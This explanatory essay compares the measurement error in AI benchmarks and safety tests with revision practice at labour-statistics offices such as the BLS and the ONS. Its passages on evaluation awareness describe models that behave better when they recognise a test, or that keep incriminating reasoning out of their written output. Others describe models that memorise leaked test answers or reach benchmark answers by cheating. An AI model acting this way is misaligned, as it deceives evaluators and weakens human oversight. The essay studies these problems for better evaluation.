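Many AI benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in the text developers use to train their models, which AI researchers call contamination. A high score may then show only that the model has memorized the answers. Survey questions about work don't have this problem because they have no correct answers that respondents could learn in advance.

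The clearest recent evidence comes from *base models*, which have been through their main training on text but not the later training to follow instructions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few solved examples and one new test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, though none of that text was in the input. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the whole question and its reference answer matched. By that standard, ERNIE-5.5-Flash, from the Chinese company Baidu, had leaked 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and it reproduced a spelling mistake in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had leaked 9 per cent.

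The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 AI benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong:

| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, but its recalculated score of 68.6 could be above or below what it would have scored without the leaks. The recalculation cuts its HumanEval score from 100 per cent to 3.7, and a model this capable would surely solve more of those problems unaided. It also misses any question that the model had memorized without reciting it word for word, which could make the score too high. The recalculation still shows that the published ranking of these four models depends on leaked questions, and the usual margin of error would not have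 revealed this.

Leaks are harder to detect in finished products because the evidence is less direct. The same researchers gave two such models 89 programming tasks, both in their original form and with changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 83.8 per cent of the originals and 68.0 per cent of the changed versions. Part of that drop may be because the changed tasks were harder. Another task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and its hidden scoring rules limit how high and low each voice may go. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four ranges, which the task never mentions. While solving 63 tasks of this general kind, it produced what appeared to be hidden scoring rules on nine, and its predecessor did so on one.

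Testers who cannot see a model's training data have tried searching the web for test questions, because anything online may have been used in training. These searches miss many memorized questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a study of six models, the share of science and mathematics questions identified as memorized was about 38 percentage points higher when researchers judged by the models' behaviour than when they searched the web.

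Contamination does not explain every good score. For *KMMMU* (2026), a test with images and questions in Korean, researchers gave three leading models the first 35 per cent of the longer questions and asked them to continue. They found no strong evidence of memorization, but the models mostly did not try to reproduce the text, so a model that had memorized it could have passed the check.

Contamination can raise a score but is unlikely to lower it, so a contaminated score is more likely to be too high than too low, even when nobody has measured the effect. A developer can reduce the risk of contamination by writing new questions. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, the company built a second version of the test from flaws dated June to August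 2026. New questions lose their advantage once they are public or once a developer trains on similar ones.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because something in the input marks it as a test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group LASR Labs, measured it in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which kind each record was. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each company scored higher than that company's older ones.

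These scores are also subject to total evaluation error. The wording of the question could lower a model's score by up to 0.08. Which model had taken part in the real conversations accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like they seemed. Li and colleagues also measured only whether models can tell tests from real conversations when asked. A model might never consider this unprompted, or might consider it and behave no differently.

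The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it acted covertly more often, and when they added reasoning about being tested, it did so less often. This is good evidence of cause and effect, at least in the model they tested. But an earlier study by Sheshadri and colleagues, which compared how models respond to requests when they appear to be under observation and when they do not, found a gap above 1 per cent in only five of 25 models, according to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026).

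*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when the models wrote that they were being tested. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intends) because the model seemed to recognise the test. Both can be true, since the effect of recognising a test seems to depend heavily on the model and the kind of test. Testers have no standard correction to apply to every score, and the size of the effect in one model is weak evidence of its size in another.

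A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting how often it writes that it is being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor could and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A low count may therefore become less informative as models improve.

Survey respondents also react to being measured, like the embarrassed job-seekers in the town example. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test distorts the result in much the same way. In both cases, a larger sample narrows the margin of error without correcting the distortion.

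Errors in a safety test are harder to check than errors in a survey. If a job-seeker falsely claims to have work, a tax record or a relative could reveal the truth. A safety test tries to measure what a model would do in circumstances that have not yet arisen, so there is no record to check the result against. It can only be compared with the model's behaviour in real use, where serious failures may be rare and hard to spot.

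Embarrassment also varies from person to person. Some job-seekers will admit to looking for work, and a few employed people may claim to be looking when they are not, so some of the errors cancel out. An AI test has in effect one respondent, so if the model behaves better under observation, every answer may shift in the same direction. A survey office can promise respondents that their answers will have no consequences for them, but a developer cannot honestly make that promise about a model, since changing the model is often the purpose of the test.

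Unlike survey interviewers, testers can put the same question to the same model a thousand times, with and without signs that it is a test, without earlier attempts affecting its answers. They can also examine the model's internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal signals of six models could tell test prompts from ordinary ones in all six, though far from perfectly. In other work, researchers trained a model to behave differently under test, then adjusted such signals so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. Reading or adjusting these signals requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders usually lack for commercial models.

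### What a list of unquantified errors gives readers

Since nobody can reliably measure how often models recognize that they are being tested, developers describe the problem in words, as the BLS does with non-response. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reported a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorized to attack. The earlier model did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra, by OpenAI's account, in 0 per cent. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh the result alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. Without that caveat, readers could have taken the 0 per cent figure as a much stronger claim.

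From such a list, readers at least learn that the margin is incomplete and where to look for the rest of the error. Outsiders can also investigate the errors it names. Decker could separate the error in the new-business forecast from the other errors because the BLS names the forecast as a source of error, documents the method and publishes the model's contribution every month.

The list can become a formality. The BLS's sentence about missing replies and mistakes would be true of any survey, and its wording would be the same whether 90 per cent of employers had replied or 50. The technical note does not give the response rate. OpenAI's remark about the absence of observed failures has a similar weakness, because it applies to every test of every model. Readers who see such sentences in every release have little reason to read them again, and a producer could cite them to excuse almost any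 later failure.

Readers are less likely to skip more specific entries. The BLS's passage on new businesses gives the direction of the error and describes the correction. OpenAI warns in the same system card that it built some safety tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the error rates on those tests do not represent ordinary use. This warning helps readers interpret the number beside it. In an earlier system card, which Messing quotes, the company explained that it calculated its intervals from repeated attempts at the same problems, which could make them too narrow.

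A change of wording can also show readers that something has changed. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low", explaining that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. When the BLS writes "changed little", readers can check the phrase against a published threshold, but the passage in the system card gives no such threshold for "low".

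A warning in words is a reasonable substitute for a number only when the error cannot be measured, as is often the case today for test recognition and leaks into private training data. Sampling error can be measured, yet *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks in which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Similarly, a developer that relies on a single judge and warns that results may depend on the judge could have measured how much they do by using several. On the safety test, Messing projected that three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49 per cent compared with one of each, though this would take 1,269 verdicts from judge models instead of 141.

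## What an error rate is a rate of

An error rate can mislead people who misunderstand what it measures, even if it comes with an accurate margin of error and a full list of other errors. Manski calls this conceptual uncertainty. Statistical offices address it by publishing exact definitions and, when they have two measures of nearly the same thing, explaining how they differ.

### Counting jobs and counting workers

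The American jobs report draws on two surveys. In the household survey, interviewers ask about 60,000 households who in them is working. In the payroll survey, employers report how many people they paid. Both surveys produce a figure for employment, but the household figure is a number of workers and the payroll figure is a number of jobs. Five imaginary people show the difference:

| Person | Household survey | Payroll survey |
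|---|---|---|
| Nurse with jobs at two hospitals | 1 | 2 |
| Self-employed plumber, business not incorporated | 1 | 0 |
| Farm labourer | 1 | 0 |
| Teacher on unpaid leave | 1 | 0 |
| Shop assistant aged 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

Both totals are correct. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists these differences in its technical note, so when the two figures diverge, readers can check whether the definitions might explain it.

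The BLS defines unemployment just as exactly. To count as unemployed, a person must have looked for a job, be available for one, and have done no work during the week that includes the 12th of the month. One paid hour that week makes someone employed, and so do 15 unpaid hours in a family business. The BLS also states that the figures do not depend on eligibility for unemployment benefits, presumably because many people assume they do.

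The denominator of the unemployment rate is the labour force, which includes only the employed and the unemployed. In October 2026, 7.1 million people were unemployed and the rate was 4.1 per cent, which implies a labour force of about 173 million. If a million of the unemployed had given up looking for work, they would have dropped out of both the unemployed count and the labour force, and the rate would have fallen to about 3.5 per cent without anyone finding a job.

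Manski points out that "actively looking" and "available" are vague terms, which leaves some doubt about how to interpret unemployment figures. The BLS reduces this doubt by asking people a series of questions about work and job search and classifying them from their answers, rather than asking whether they are unemployed. Economists who disagree with the criteria still know what they are.

### One model, three rates

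In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported a "hallucination rate" of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Many readers would take this to mean that 59 of every 100 answers were false.

The figure comes from a test of factual knowledge that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed for the firm. A judge model sorts each response into one of four groups. Asked for the heating value of coal coke, for example, a model that answers "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a model that admits it is not certain has not attempted the question. The rate is then:

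hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers. The 59 per cent is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, so it describes how often the model guesses when it does not know.

Suppose a model with this rate answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and gives no partly correct answers. Of the other 40, it gets 59 per cent wrong, which is about 24, and declines to answer 16. It therefore gets 24 per cent of all the questions wrong, and 29 per cent of the 84 it attempted. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the 29 per cent. The 59 per cent is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the model tends to decline a question rather than answer it wrongly.

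Even the 29 per cent would not describe everyday use. The questions are hard enough that only an expert should know the answers, the model cannot search the web, and it is told that declining to answer is better than being wrong.

Jackson and colleagues had a good reason to choose this denominator. Ordinary accuracy scores reward guessing, because a guess is sometimes right and a refusal never is, and a separate measure of guessing shows which models do it. The rate also depends less on how many easy questions the test contains. If the tester in the example dropped 20 questions that the model had answered correctly, its hallucination rate would stay the same, while the share of wrong answers among all questions would rise from 24 to 30 per cent. Artificial Analysis made a change of this kind in October 2026, when it removed "saturated" questions, presumably those that most leading models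 already answered correctly, from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Most models' overall scores fell. The firm published the old and new scores together and explained that the models had not got worse.

The drawback is that the rate can rise while a model improves. If a successor answered 80 questions correctly, got 13 wrong and declined 7, its hallucination rate would be 65 per cent, although it gave about half as many wrong answers as its predecessor. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the revised test, answers 79 per cent of questions correctly. Its overall score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12 per cent wrong, which is more than half of the questions it fails to answer correctly. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, and one of the lowest rates, 8 per cent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

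The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. Jackson and colleagues published the accuracy and hallucination rates of two 2025 models, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and xAI's Grok 4, and the other figures here follow by arithmetic:

| Per 100 questions | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16 | 39 |
| Wrong | 22 | 39 |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 62 | 22 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 26% | 64% |
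| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 22% | 39% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | about 58% | about 50% |

Haiku does much better than Grok 4 on the published rate. But it has so little knowledge of this material that when it does answer, it is wrong more often than right, and wrong more often than Grok 4. The last row ignores partly correct answers. Including them would lower both figures and probably not change the order. Haiku might still be the better choice for a system that can look up whatever the model declines to answer, a use that Jackson and colleagues suggest for such models.

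### One word for different tests

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI reported 4.2 per cent, down from 12.2, on an "internal hallucination benchmark" on its launch page for the model.

These figures do not contradict each other, because they seem to describe different behaviour. OpenAI's benchmark appears to measure how often the model makes misleading claims about its own abilities, since the company describes such a test on the same page and reports a threefold improvement on it. Readers had little help to see this. The Next Web (2026) wrote that Astra's "hallucination rate" had fallen from 12.2 to 4.2 per cent, which a reader might take to mean that about one answer in 25 was false. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini,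 2026) quotes two Stanford researchers as saying that the system card contained "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate even the simplest margin of error.

OpenAI defined another measure much better. The system card's section on hallucinations reports how often a reply contains any factual error, using conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for mistakes. OpenAI warns, as it does for some of its safety tests, that these rates do not represent ordinary use.

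### Whether there are concepts to define

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. Critics of AI evaluation argue that the field's problems start with construct validity, because it has many formulas but few agreed concepts for them to measure.

Recent reviews give this argument some support. Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies and found no broad safety protocol that organizations apply consistently to leading models. Testers differ in the attacks they try, the number of attempts they allow and the judges they use, so two "safety" scores may not be comparable. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 AI benchmarks. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat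 the test. Where more than one organization had reported the same measurement, the results differed by more than 5 per cent in about half the cases. That finding covers little of the data, because 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one organization.

Some of this divergence comes from test settings that a benchmark's name does not specify. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, in a more powerful harness (the software and tools around the model). According to Forlini, it scored 63 per cent in the test's standard harness. OpenAI maintains that its settings better match real-world performance. It may be right, but that would mean the two scores measure different things.

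Reuel and colleagues propose tracing every score to an exact source. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of competition problems, actually refers to accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a 500-problem subset. Tracing scores this way would serve roughly the same purpose for AI benchmarks as the BLS's list of differences between its surveys, but it would not settle whether MATH-500 measures mathematical ability.

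Defenders of AI evaluation can reply that unemployment had no natural definition either. A conference of labour statisticians convened by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted an international definition in 1954 and has revised its standards several times since, notably in 1982 and 2013. The rule that one hour of paid work makes someone employed is a choice that many people would make differently, but it is useful because statistical offices apply it consistently and publish it. AI evaluation is a young field, so its current disagreements are weak evidence that it cannot reach conventions of its own.

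This reply is persuasive about any single, well-described behaviour but less so about "hallucination". Labour statisticians were arguing over where to draw a line within one familiar condition, being out of work. AI developers use "hallucination" for false statements about the world and also, it seems, for a model's false claims about what it can do. A model could improve on one and get worse on the other, so the two need separate definitions and, preferably, separate names.

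AI evaluators also have less time to agree on a test, and one that took a committee ten years would probably be obsolete by the time it was ready. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which were highly saturated, meaning that the leading models' scores were so close together that small gaps between them meant little. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, the saturation rate was 42.9 per cent.

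A tester could keep the same formula for the hallucination rate while replacing the questions, much as the BLS keeps its definition of unemployment while the households in its sample change. But each new sample of households represents the same population, whereas no one can say what population the new questions represent. Readers could therefore compare models that answered the same questions, but they could not safely compare a 2026 rate with a 2028 one. Statistical offices treat comparability over time as part of a figure's quality. When the Bureau of Economic Analysis changes its definition of GDP, it revises the historical figures to match. An AI tester could do something similar by running older models on the new questions for as long as those models remain available.

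### Who could fix a definition

A fixed, published definition is easier to apply to AI than a margin of error. It requires only a written rule and a publisher who follows it, with no random sample or better source to check against later. Artificial Analysis already publishes its formula and applies it to every model it tests.

The simplest improvement would be for testers to publish the four counts behind the rate: correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. Readers could then calculate whichever share they needed, as they can with the BLS's separate figures for the employed and the unemployed. If a single rate became the official one, developers could lower it by training models to decline more questions, a problem the BLS does not have with its respondents. The lower rate would look like progress, but readers with the counts would see that the number of correct answers had fallen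 too.

Agreeing on the names is harder. A developer that defines its own measures can choose the most flattering denominator, and Artificial Analysis has no authority over how others use the word. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety test, could bring companies together, but it is an industry body. NIST seems a better candidate because it is a public institution that works on measurement standards and has already published the distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy. It could negotiate shared terms with its counterparts abroad, much as labour statisticians did through the International Labour Organization.

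NIST could not force companies to adopt its terms, but regulators and large customers could ask for figures that use them. NIST could start with a rule that anyone who publishes a rate must state its numerator and denominator beside it. It would not have to decide what hallucination really is.

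## Revisions and corrections

A figure with a clear definition can still change after publication. Statistical offices change theirs for four main reasons:

- Late data arrive, such as payroll reports from employers that missed the first deadline.
- A fuller source becomes available. Once a year the BLS replaces its survey-based job count with a count from tax records.
- The method changes. Since the January 2026 figures, the BLS has used the current month's survey in its forecast for new businesses.
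- Someone finds a mistake, such as a mistyped number or a wrong formula.

Mistakes lead to corrections, and the other three causes lead to revisions.

One published change can have several causes. In its *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut the March 2025 job count from its payroll survey, Current Employment Statistics (CES), by 862,000. The bureau had also rebuilt its data on banks, and it calculated that the cut would have been 861,000 without that work, so readers could see that the rebuilding accounted for almost none of the change.

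### From the first estimate to the tax records

The BLS publishes its first jobs estimate for a month early in the next month, then revises it in each of the following two months. According to the Cleveland Fed, about 55 per cent of participating employers have reported by the first estimate and 91 per cent by the second. The share rises only slightly after that, so most late replies arrive in time for the first revision. The BLS also recalculates its seasonal factors each time, because each new month of data slightly changes its estimate of the usual seasonal pattern. Decker found that new seasonal factors accounted for about two-thirds of these revisions to private-sector jobs between 2021 and 2024, but less than a tenth in 2025, when late replies mattered much more.

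After the third estimate, the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not change its jobs figure until the benchmark revision, which it announces in preliminary form in August or September and in final form in February. The bureau's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) gave a cut of 911,000 jobs for March 2025. The final cut, announced the following February, was smaller, at 862,000, because the states had continued to update their tax records.

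The BLS replaces only the March figure with the count from tax records. If it stopped there, the entire error would look like a sudden loss of 862,000 jobs in a single month. It therefore spreads the error back in a straight line to the previous March, which an earlier benchmark revision has already settled. If R is the revision and k is the number of months since the previous March, then:

adjustment = R × k / 12

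| Month | Share of the revision | Change in the job count |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 1/12 | −72,000 |
| May 2024 | 2/12 | −144,000 |
| September 2024 | 6/12 | −431,000 |
| February 2025 | 11/12 | −790,000 |
| March 2025 | 12/12 | −862,000 |

The cut grows by about 72,000 every month, so the BLS lowers each of the twelve monthly job gains by about that much. A gain of 150,000 becomes 78,000, and a gain of 50,000 becomes a loss of 22,000. These figures are before seasonal adjustment, which the BLS then redoes.

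The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that the straight line reflects an assumption that the error built up at a steady rate. If the survey had gone wrong mainly in the winter, the BLS would still take 72,000 jobs off every summer month. Decker points out that the benchmark revision adds little information about changes within the year, so much of the noise in the monthly survey stays in the published history permanently. Decker suggests, among other things, realigning the figures with the tax records more than once a year.

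For the months after March, the BLS keeps the growth rates from the survey but applies them to the lower starting level, and it updates its forecast for new businesses. In all, 21 months of unadjusted figures change. The BLS also applies new seasonal factors to the previous five years.

### Size and direction

The benchmark revision for March 2025 was 0.5 per cent of all jobs, compared with an average absolute revision of 0.2 per cent over ten years. It would have been about 200,000 jobs larger if the BLS had not improved its forecast for new businesses for part of that year.

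The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) lowers the national job count for March 2026 by only 79,000, or 0.1 per cent. The revision is small because larger errors in individual industries nearly cancelled out. The bureau had counted 154,600 too many jobs in retail and 135,100 too few in transport and warehousing, where the error was 2 per cent of the industry's jobs. The figures for a single industry could therefore be much less accurate than the national total.

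Large revisions often come when the economy changes direction, which is when users most need accurate early figures. *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (Baker, 2026) lists an upward revision of 752,000 jobs in 2006, at the peak of the housing boom, and a downward revision of 902,000 in 2009, during the recession that followed.

Readers can judge a producer's record only if it keeps its old figures. A *vintage* is the value of a figure as it stood on a given publication date. Statisticians arrange vintages in a *revision triangle*, with a row for each release and a column for each month the figures describe. This is a small piece of one for monthly job gains in 2026:

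| Release | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 133,000 | 29,000 | |
| November | 186,000 | 60,000 | 165,000 |

Each column shows the successive estimates for one month. With enough columns, anyone can calculate two averages. The *mean revision* keeps the signs, so revisions of +50,000 and −50,000 average zero. The *mean absolute revision* drops the signs, so the same two revisions average 50,000.

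The Cleveland Fed compared the BLS's third estimate of each monthly job change with the latest available figure, for 1980 to 2025. The mean revision was −4,512 jobs, well within the margin of error of 122,000, so the estimates were not consistently too high or too low over the whole period. Individual revisions were often large, and half were below −59,000 or above +57,000. A mean near zero is also compatible with long runs of revisions in one direction. The benchmark revisions for 2024 and 2025 were both large cuts, and Decker finds that the two monthly revisions have also tended to be downward in recent years.

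The Cleveland Fed also tested whether the pattern of revisions had changed at some point and found no structural break. Revisions have been larger recently, but they were just as large in 2007–2009, so this looks like the return of an old pattern after some unusually calm years. In Decker's figures, the average revision between the first and third estimates, ignoring signs, was 0.065 per cent of private jobs in 2020–2025, compared with 0.028 per cent in 2015–2019. With today's 135 million private jobs, that is about 88,000 jobs compared with 38,000.

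The Cleveland Fed found that past benchmark revisions help predict future ones. Ideally, revisions would be unpredictable, because a statistics office would include any change it could foresee in its first estimate. Until the early 2000s, the BLS did something like this by projecting past benchmark revisions forward into its current figures. The link has weakened in recent years but remains statistically significant in most versions of the test.

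### The UK's 2023 revision

In September 2023 the ONS raised its estimates of economic growth during the pandemic. It revised the fall in GDP in 2020 from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent, and the growth in 2021 from 7.6 to 8.7 per cent. Together these changes raised the estimated size of the economy in 2021 by about 1.7 per cent. They also moved the estimate of GDP at the end of 2021 from 1.2 per cent below its pre-pandemic level to 0.6 per cent above it.

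Britain's recovery had seemed to lag behind those of similar countries, but the GDP upgrade put it roughly in line with them, as City AM's *ONS to review 'best practice' for data revisions after GDP upgrade* explained. The Economist's headline was "Britain's statisticians fix a blunder and find a bigger economy". Within about a week, the ONS had asked its regulator to review how it handled revisions.

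Much of the trouble came from how early estimates are made. GDP counts the value that firms add, which is their sales minus what they buy from other firms. Six weeks after a quarter ends, the ONS has reasonable data on sales but no quarterly source for those purchases, so it assumes they are the usual share of sales. Suppose a caterer normally sells £100 million of meals and buys £60 million of supplies, adding £40 million. In the pandemic its sales fall to £70 million. The ONS would assume purchases of £42 million and estimate added value at £28 million. If the caterer actually cut its purchases to £38 million, it added £32 million, and the early estimate is an eighth too low. The ONS can check such assumptions only about two years later, when it has detailed annual data and can reconcile output, spending and income.

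The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Revisions of estimates of UK Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* (2023) concluded that the ONS's approach was "appropriate and well managed" and that the more extreme criticisms were misplaced. The ONS was the first statistical office to carry out a full reconciliation for 2021, and other countries that followed made revisions of similar size. The press had, in effect, reported a revision as a correction. In the regulator's view, critics were reacting less to the size of the revision than to the fact that it challenged the accepted story.

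The regulator was more critical of the ONS's communication. It objected to sentences such as "GDP increased by 0.3%", which present an estimate as a fact. The ONS gave little indication that a change of 0.1 or 0.2 per cent was probably noise, although a later revision could turn a small rise into a fall. Users also had to piece together explanations from several old articles. The regulator wanted uncertainty to be a key message of each release, with charts showing the range of possible values, and cited research finding that this need not reduce trust. Keoghan (2023), a deputy national statistician at the ONS, welcomed the main finding in a letter replying to the regulator.

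The verdict that the process was sound needs some qualification. Four of the regulator's eight requirements concerned better or faster data, including data on firms' purchases, which implies that better sources could have made the revision smaller. The government was still reporting progress on new sources and methods in *Update on the Office for Statistic Regulation's review into GDP* (2025). Early estimates also inform the Bank of England's reports and the Chancellor's budgets, so officials spent two years making decisions with figures that the ONS then replaced. Revising the figures could not undo those decisions, but it showed how far off an early estimate can be.

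### What AI developers change after release

Developers also revise system cards after publication, and some list the changes at the front. On 6 March 2026, 17 days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's reported score on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that a model has to answer by searching the web. An improved check had found nine more answers that the model reached in unintended ways. Anthropic marked all nine wrong, and the score fell from 74.72 to 74.01 per cent.

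Nine questions out of 1,266 are 0.71 per cent. The simple margin of error for a score of 74 per cent on this many questions is about 2.4 points at the 95 per cent level, more than three times the size of the correction.

Anthropic handled a second score differently. The check flagged 11 answers from a version in which several copies of the model work together. Anthropic blocked the web pages that leaked the solutions and reran those questions, and the model still got five right. If Anthropic had also rerun the nine questions it marked wrong in the first score, the model might have got about four right at that rate, which would have put the first score at about 74.3. The second score fell from 82.62 to 82.07 per cent, a drop of seven questions, but the entry accounts for only six. Readers can notice this discrepancy because Anthropic published the counts as well as the percentages.

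Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent set-up, so any other single-agent scores in the card still depend on the older, weaker check. A statistical office that improves its method normally recalculates earlier figures to keep the series comparable. Recalculating can be expensive for an AI developer, but marking known cheating as wrong takes little work once someone has found it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has four dated lists of changes, including four small corrections to scores. Sonnet 4.6 had two more. All six corrections lowered the scores, by 0.3 points on average. Five followed from better detection of cheating, which can only lower a score, so the first published scores on such tests tended to be slightly too high. A mean revision reveals this kind of pattern, although six corrections from one company are very few.

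These lists also record changes to commitments. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic changed its description of an earlier promise to write reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model might deliberately undermine people's work. The promise had appeared to cover "all future models" more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and the new description covered "all future frontier models". Anthropic explained that the new wording matched its original commitment. A week later it released Sonnet 4.6, which it does not regard as a frontier model, with a short analysis instead of a full report, because it judged that the model posed no more sabotage risk than Opus 4.6. The entry about the promise appears in the same list as a correction of 0.1 points to a test score. Separate lists for scores, commitments and typing errors would serve readers better.

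A description of an AI model can also become outdated because the system changes, as the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows. These are two versions of one model, and only Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected several charts labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". It also rewrote its description of some safeguards because it had changed the safeguards themselves, although the earlier description had been accurate when written. Statistical offices rarely face this problem, because the number of jobs in March 2025 does not change after March 2025. When a system changes, the old description should stay available with its dates, as a record of what users had at the time. Anthropic kept part of the old description in the section on the model's welfare.

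### Re-estimating a model's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, revises its figures more like a statistical office does. It publishes a *time horizon* for each model, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), so the set was becoming too easy. In January 2026 METR introduced a larger set and re-estimated older models on it, going back at least to the GPT-4 of March 2023. METR let readers compare the two by keeping the original series alongside the new one on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also has a dated log of changes. Statisticians similarly run the old and new versions together for a while when they change a method.

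In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure had penalised large values of β, which made every curve too flat. If a model succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, its curve reaches 50 per cent at 10.1 hours with a β of 0.60 and at 12.4 hours with a β of 0.55. The flatter curve gives a time horizon more than two hours longer from the same results.

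Removing the penalty cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those of earlier models less. The effect was uneven because the strongest models already succeeded on most of the tasks, which put their time horizons near the end of the data, where the shape of the curve matters most.

Other choices affect the estimates at least as much. Using only the tasks that METR keeps private would cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR estimates that errors in the human completion times might have inflated the original figure by a similar proportion, though it is very unsure of this. Most of the alternatives METR tried lowered the estimates for recent models, but the results stayed within its confidence intervals, which often range from half the estimate to double it.

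Outsiders have also re-estimated the figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included people who had attempted a task and failed, and the time horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent. Their doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The speed of progress is therefore safer to quote than any one model's time horizon.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to question the time-horizon scale. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

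By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were becoming harder to measure. METR will probably have to keep adding tasks and re-estimating its figures for as long as models improve this quickly.

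### Whether a better source arrives

The benchmark revision makes sense only if the tax records are more accurate than the survey. They probably are, since nearly all employers have to file them, but Baker suggests that some employers may have included workers without legal status in their survey replies and left them out of their tax filings. If so, some of the recent downward revisions replaced a better count with a worse one. The evidence is limited. The revision for March 2025 was larger in hotels and restaurants (0.9 per cent) than overall (0.6 per cent after seasonal adjustment), but Baker says a serious test would need more detailed industry data. The BLS describes the revision as the difference between two counts, each with its own errors.

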